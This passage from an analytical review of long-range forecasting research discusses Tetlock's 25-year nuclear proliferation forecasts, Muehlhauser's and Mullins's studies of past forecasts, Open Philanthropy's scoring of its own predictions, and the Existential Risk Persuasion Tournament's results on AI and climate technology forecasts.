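Tetlock and colleagues used each person's five-year forecast as f and calculated the 10-year and 25-year forecasts it implied, with T equal to 2 and 5. A five-year forecast of 20% implies 36% and 67%. Someone who answered 50% and 80% would be 14 and 13 points away, or 13.5 on average. The average gap across the study was 8 points, compared with 10 points when the implied forecasts were calculated by simple addition. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher raised their later forecasts by less than the formula implied.

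The answer scale makes this test hard to interpret. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Suppose a forecaster sees a 4% risk in each five-year period. The risk is then about 8% over 10 years and 18% over 25 years, so the forecaster would answer 0%, 10% and 20% for the three horizons. The formula, applied to the recorded zero, gives zero at both longer horizons, so a perfectly consistent forecaster appears to be off by an average of 15 percentage points.

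Tetlock and colleagues also link accuracy to consistency, because the nuclear experts' forecasts were closest to the formula. But in their regression, expertise did not significantly predict the size of the gap (p = 0.31). The formula also assumes constant risk, and a forecaster may have good reasons to expect a particular country's risk to rise or fall.

### Objections to the 25-year results

Tetlock and colleagues describe a debate between "Radical Skeptics", who expect long-range forecasting to become futile quickly, and "Moderate Meliorists", who expect it to work on some topics. They concede the sceptics' complaint that the topics were slow-moving, and propose that in future each side nominate difficult questions for the other. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well people forecast elections or recessions decades ahead, but they count against the view that nobody can forecast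 anything in politics at that range.

Sceptics can also object that many of the questions were easy, since predicting that Sweden would not go nuclear takes no special knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts were still more accurate when the analysis treated only the three countries that went nuclear as hard cases, and again when it added Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The larger set is the fairer test because, when every country in a set goes nuclear, the highest forecasts always score best, even if they come from someone who gives every country a high probability.

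A similar doubt applies to the skill scores, because the base-rate forecast gives Pakistan and Sweden the same 12%. That forecast does have the unfair benefit of hindsight, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew how many countries would go nuclear. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a tougher benchmark, a short checklist of four questions: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could make it stop. They think such a list might reproduce much of the experts' judgement, but they did not score one against the experts.

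The small samples are a more serious weakness. The test behind the experts' lead treats 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as separate cases, but six of them concern Pakistan, and five of those resolved "yes" because of its 1998 tests. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests. The study also included no superforecasters, because both surveys took place long before the GJP existed. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that selecting superforecasters improves accuracy by 25% to 40%, but that estimate comes from short-range work.

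Rounding to zero matters less for accuracy than for consistency. Replacing a 4% forecast with 0% improves the Brier score by 0.0016 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by about 0.08 if it does. Rounding has a much larger effect on the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a 0% forecast if the event happens. Tetlock and colleagues therefore replaced the zeros with 1% when calculating that score.

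Tetlock and colleagues tested whether the experts' lead depended on how history happened to turn out. When they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the lead rose slightly, from d = 0.40 to 0.43. When they added Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, it fell only to 0.36. In a later reply, they wrote that a chain reaction "in the Arab world and beyond" would quickly erase the experts' edge, but that would take a wider spread than the one they tested.

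Poast raises a different objection, that good theories produce conditional forecasts. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war. The prediction looks wrong for Western and Central Europe, but he had assumed that NATO would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Tetlock and colleagues accept that policymakers would gain more from knowing how sanctions might change the risk of an Iranian bomb than from a single probability, but the 25-year data contain no conditional forecasts.

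### Projections to 50 and 100 years

Tetlock and colleagues extended their results further by fitting a log-logistic curve, in which the Brier score after t years is

1 ÷ (1 + (t/α)^−β).

The score starts at zero, on the assumption that forecasters know the present. It reaches 0.5 when t equals α and then rises towards 1, with β controlling the curve's shape. On this projection, nuclear experts would still clearly beat someone who always answers 50% at 100 years, while border forecasters would do no better than that person after just over 50 years.

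The data cover only three horizons, so the result beyond 25 years depends on the chosen curve. The curve's upper limit is also implausible because it is above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Forecasters who knew they had no information could give that answer every time. Even 0.25 is easy to beat for rare events. If countries kept going nuclear at the rate in the study, about 23% of the candidates would do so within 50 years, and a base-rate forecast would score about 0.17. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the projections will also fail if the underlying pace of change shifts.

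The 1997 group did make some forecasts this distant, on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Horizon | Nuclear experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack occurred in the first 25 years, so the experts have the better record so far. That record doesn't help anyone choose between the two groups' longer forecasts, which are nearly identical. It is also fragile, because the experts earned it by giving a low probability to an event that has not happened. If someone had used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score for the first two horizons would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73.

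## Muehlhauser's 2019 report and the multi-year tests since

Muehlhauser's 2019 report had to use other evidence on long-range forecasting because Tetlock and colleagues did not publish their 25-year results until 2023. His employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), uses long-range forecasts to help decide which research to fund. Muehlhauser explained in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) that he was studying the track record of such forecasts to inform the organization's long-term giving and its "hits-based giving", which means backing projects that will probably fail but would do a great deal of good if they succeeded.

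Muehlhauser wrote that the best test would be a series of experiments in which people use different methods to forecast many kinds of events. But each experiment would take at least ten years, so he looked for forecasts whose target dates had already passed. He found a few studies that had scored large collections of them. He considered scoring others himself, decided it would take too much work, and commissioned a new study.

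### Seven obstacles

Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why past forecasts are hard to learn from:

1. Many are too vague to judge. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because it doesn't define "reliable".
2. Some precise forecasts are still hard to check. One from 1967 said the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.
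3. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% confident in each and a poor one if they were 90% confident.
4. There is usually no simple benchmark to compare them with, so nobody can tell how hard the forecasts were.
5. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Many projects had no plan to check the results, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known ones ever did.
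6. Few studies can show why some forecasts were better than others, because they did not randomly assign people to different methods.
7. The forecasts may differ too much from the ones a grantmaker needs.

Forecasters can get around vagueness by naming a judge in advance and predicting the judge's verdict. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether there would be "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. It named two judges and three physicists to settle any disagreement. Muehlhauser warns that this can be expensive, and that forecasters have to predict the judges' psychology as well as the event.

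### The study Muehlhauser commissioned

Muehlhauser commissioned the study from the team that produced Fye and colleagues' 2013 analysis of technology forecasts, whose methods he thought particularly transparent. Their firm's earlier work had found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) extended the approach to other subjects, including population, energy and the economy.

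Mullins extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could establish what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast generally counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 would count as a success if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. Mullins estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, and concluded that all three groups beat guessing and that none was more accurate than the others.

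But the 30% rule makes distant forecasts easier to get right, because a ten-year forecast can be off by three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Mullins's figure for guessing is an average that assumes events could fall anywhere in a 59-year span. On that assumption, a guess would succeed about 12% of the time at ten years (7 years out of 59) and 32% at thirty (19 out of 59). So the forecasters' lead over guessing probably shrank at longer horizons, even though their success rate did not.

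Mullins also treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1975, a forecaster wrote that the world's deep-space communication stations in 1985 would consist of two 64-metre antennas and one 26-metre antenna at sites in California, Spain and Australia. Mullins marked this as wrong by 13 years because it had already been true in 1972. But the forecaster was describing what would exist in 1985, and never said it would be new.

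Muehlhauser gives other examples. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which was fairly close, but the forecast counted as a failure because the rate had reached 55% in 1985. The rule could also make forecasts look too accurate. A forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 doesn't predict an event that can be dated, and Mullins gave many forecasts like this a timing error of zero.

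The study's finding that all seven forecasting methods beat guessing is also mistaken. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded in only 10 of 58 cases, or 17%. Mullins's test did not show that these forecasts were worse than guessing, but that is not evidence that they were better. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so their low score may reflect that report more than experts in general.

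### What Muehlhauser concluded

Muehlhauser's main finding was that "it is difficult to learn much of value from those exercises". His report shows neither that long-range forecasting works nor that it fails. He advised against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study, though he thought others might rescore its forecasts by better methods. Open Philanthropy planned to keep making long-range forecasts so it could eventually learn from its own record.

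Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's studies came closest to avoiding the seven obstacles, but doubted that their questions resembled those a grantmaker asks. Tetlock chose questions that had clear answers and were suited to forecasting from base rates. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly while preparing a grant, often in imprecise terms and about things with no clear base rate, including some events that had never happened.

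These differences suggest that grantmakers would be less accurate than Tetlock's experts, but other differences suggest the opposite. Many of the staff had trained in calibration and knew Tetlock's results, whereas few if any of his experts had trained in calibration. Some grants also depended on stable trends continuing, and that may be easier to predict than which party will control a legislature after two elections. Muehlhauser did not know whether Open Philanthropy's questions were harder or easier overall.

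### Open Philanthropy's own forecasts

Open Philanthropy later scored some of these predictions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had marked 743 of them as true or false. One prediction gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018.

The average Brier score was 0.217 on the 0-to-1 scale. About half of the predicted events happened, so the natural baseline is to always answer 50%, which scores 0.25. Measured against that baseline, the staff had a skill of 0.13. Their probabilities were mostly well calibrated, except at the top of the range, where only five of the eight events they rated above 90% happened, according to Open Philanthropy's data. The staff were much weaker at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Muehlhauser thought this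 was because good calibration mainly requires knowing the limits of one's knowledge, while telling events apart requires research, and staff made most predictions in seconds or minutes.

Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and forecast horizon. But about half of the predictions had horizons of two years or less, and only 13% had horizons of four years or more. Long forecasts probably made up an even smaller share of those already scored, because they take longest to resolve.

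Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard, which could hide a decline in accuracy. They may also have chosen distant events that depended on only a few predictable steps. For example, a delay to a research project pushes back its results without making them harder to predict. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, and may have resolved unclear cases in their own favor. The results are therefore weak evidence about horizons of two to four years and almost no evidence about ten.

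### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

None of these studies compared superforecasters with anyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute made that comparison in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote about the tournament with the institute. They answered questions about artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

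The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* evaluates the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so its results cover horizons of at most about three years. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had almost identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

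This is a harder comparison than those in the GJP and at Good Judgment Inc., where superforecasters beat regular volunteers and casual users of a public website. The tournament's experts knew the subject, and the superforecasters did not beat them. The two groups could read each other's arguments, so either might have done worse without the other to learn from.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would place a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of this gap may come from effort, because the public only answered a survey, while the tournament offered rewards and debate.

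Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or trends that continued. A short test like this favours the no-change rule. Suppose ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. There is a 74% chance that none of them happens, and then someone who says 0% every time scores better than someone who correctly says 3%.

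Combining forecasts made much more difference than choosing between superforecasters and experts. The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Weak evidence suggested that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the extended trend.

### How the two groups did on AI and climate technology

The groups had similar overall scores but differed on AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

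| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, but the superforecasters were closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual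 figure was 0.01 million.

In both fields, superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did, which helped them on climate technology but hurt them on AI. In the GJP, they had also assigned lower probabilities to change than regular forecasters did, which helped them on political questions where the status quo usually held.

The AI results favour the experts, but how strongly is unclear. For each of the four outcomes, the experts' probability was between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in AI could have raised all four results. If the four should count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' forecasts by somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

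In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clearly resolved by June 2023. Here too, the combined forecast underestimated progress on benchmarks, but it overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. There was no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead. The forecasts came from the Metaculus community, so they don't show how superforecasters would have done.

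Forecasters have also sometimes overestimated AI performance on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that survey respondents predicted too high a score on one test, though Epoch thought the error was too small to matter much.

### Using superforecasters' probabilities for AI milestones

These results are a reason not to favor superforecasters over specialists when they disagree about AI. For example, on one tournament question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while domain experts gave 9%. The resolved questions suggest that 1% may be too low, but they don't show that 9% is right, especially since only five domain experts answered this question.

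A correction based on benchmarks may also be wrong for other milestones. The Metaculus results show that people can underestimate test scores while overestimating other kinds of progress. Raising every superforecaster estimate about AI could therefore make some of them worse, particularly those for milestones that depend on businesses or governments adopting the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected newer forecasts through *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts differed on few questions, but where they did, the experts tended to expect more progress. This comparison can't show which group is more accurate until the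 questions resolve.

The tournament offers little evidence that good short-range forecasters have more reliable views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. Participants' accuracy therefore gives little reason to favour either the high or the low estimates.

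More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including some on the economic effects of AI. Researchers will then be able to compare superforecasters directly with experts over nearly eight years, and see whether people who did well over three years still do well over the longer period.
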